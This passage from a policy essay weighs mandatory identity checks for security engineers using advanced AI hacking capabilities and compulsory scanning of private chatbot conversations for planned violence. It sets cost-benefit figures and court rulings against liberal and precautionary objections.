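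The check would stop fewer attacks than it might seem, though. Spies can obtain false documents, and criminals can steal a verified user's account. Other attackers don't need new exploits, like the one who got into hundreds of firewalls mainly through weak passwords. Because open-weight models catch up within months, the check may also soon stop being worthwhile for any particular ability.

A less intrusive option would be to check the target instead of the person. An engineer could prove control of a server by placing a code on it, as website owners already do to get security certificates. This would work for testing a live network, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from developing an exploit on their own copy of the software and then using it on someone else's server.

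A better option is for a separate organisation to check the engineer's documents and give the AI company only an anonymous token confirming that the engineer was verified. The organisation would reveal the engineer's name only if a court ordered it to. If this works nearly as well as giving the company a copy of a passport, a rule that requires the copy fails the third question.

If 200,000 security workers each spent two hours on the check, at $75 an hour, their time would cost $30 million. The ransomware attack on the American company Change Healthcare in 2024 cost its owner around $3 billion, so the check would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such attack by just one percentage point. But some researchers would lose much more than two hours. A researcher without accepted documents could lose the tool entirely, and one who lives under a repressive government might be afraid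 to be on any list of people who can break into computers.

With anonymous tokens, an appeal and an expiry date, the measure is probably justified for the newest abilities. This depends on how many serious attackers would fail the check and have nothing else to use. If very few would, the check would burden honest engineers with almost no benefit. A liberal would still prefer to let each company decide whether to check, so that users could go elsewhere, and would worry about what a future government might do with the names. A precautionary reader would want the check to be compulsory, since attackers will look for a company that doesn't check, and might want to extend it to people who download models.

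### Scanning every private conversation

Suppose a law required every AI company to scan all conversations with software for signs of planned violence, have staff read the flagged ones, and report dangerous users to the police. Preventing murder is a legitimate aim, but the law's aim would have to stay that specific, because a law against "harmful conversations" could expand as CoCom's export controls did.

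Scanning would catch some people, especially impulsive ones who confide in a chatbot. But real plotters are so rare that most people it flagged would be innocent, and careful attackers could avoid it by running a model on their own computers.

Full scanning should be judged by how many more lives it would save than a narrower law, because the narrower law would save some of the same people. If full scanning prevented 20 murders a year and led specialists to investigate 10,000 innocent people, that would be 500 investigations for each life saved. Some people might accept that. But suppose a law that made companies report only explicit and imminent threats would prevent 15 murders and lead to 1,000 such investigations. Full scanning would then save five more lives but lead to 9,000 more investigations, or 1,800 for each extra life. Whether that is justified depends a lot on what an investigation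 involves. A brief phone call is a small burden, but the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody, and he denies any guilt.

Monitoring conversations with AI would also harm people who don't misuse it. They might stop asking about violent thoughts or abusive partners, and a government could later turn the system against its critics. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, but found that Britain's system lacked some of them, including independent approval. In 2024 it held that Russia could not make the messaging service Telegram decrypt messages in a way that would weaken encryption for all its users.

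On current evidence, compulsory scanning of everything fails the test, mainly because nobody has shown that it would prevent many more deaths than narrower reporting. That could change if companies published how many of the people they reported turned out to be dangerous, and how many of those the police would have found anyway.

Even with good figures, many liberals would still object to searching people who have given no reason for suspicion. They might accept a company openly scanning its own service if people could choose another service or run a model at home. Someone who favors precaution would answer that the freedom to choose an unmonitored model is not reassuring if one of those models can help somebody kill millions.

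That argument strongly supports looking for signs of mass killing, but only weakly supports looking for every kind of violence. A detector for a few listed viruses, like the one on the novelist's computer, would address the catastrophe much more directly and leave most conversations alone. The precautionary reader can object that nobody can list a danger before discovering it, and a liberal has no complete answer to this. But a scanner for dangers nobody could yet describe would have to flag almost anything unusual, and much of that would be ordinary scientific curiosity.
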